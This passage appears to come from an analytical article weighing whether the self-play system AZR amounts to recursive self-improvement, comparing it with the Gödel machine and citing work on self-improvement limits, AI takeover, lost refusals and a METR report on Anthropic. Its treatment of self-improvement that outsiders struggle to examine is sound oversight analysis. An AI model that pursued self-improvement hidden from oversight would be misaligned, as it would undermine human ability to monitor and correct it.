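AZR differs from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, to which one LessWrong participant compared it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Gödel machine as an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. AZR can't change its training code and doesn't prove that any update helps. The paper also cites a definition of recursive self-improvement that requires a system to get better at improving itself, not just at performing tasks. AZR meets this definition only weakly, because a better model can write harder puzzles but still learns from them with the same algorithm.

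*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that AI's growing participation in research isn't enough to show sustained self-improvement, and that improving one component need not make a system better at research in general. By that standard, AZR's higher scores in coding and maths are weak evidence that it could help design its successor.

As Chen and colleagues describe the sceptical position, current systems lack the abilities most likely to drive rapid self-improvement, including choosing which problems are worth working on. AZR's proposer does choose problems, but its reward measures only how often the solver succeeds, so it cannot distinguish a puzzle that could lead to a useful discovery from an equally difficult one that is pointless.

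Chen and colleagues also note that the sceptical results set no limit on what bounded self-improvement could achieve under human direction. An AZR-like curriculum could therefore still matter as one part of a company's larger training process, where outsiders might find it much harder to examine. Zhao and colleagues released AZR's models, so other groups could test them for lost refusals. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), however, cites a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI assistance caused most of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, but Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.
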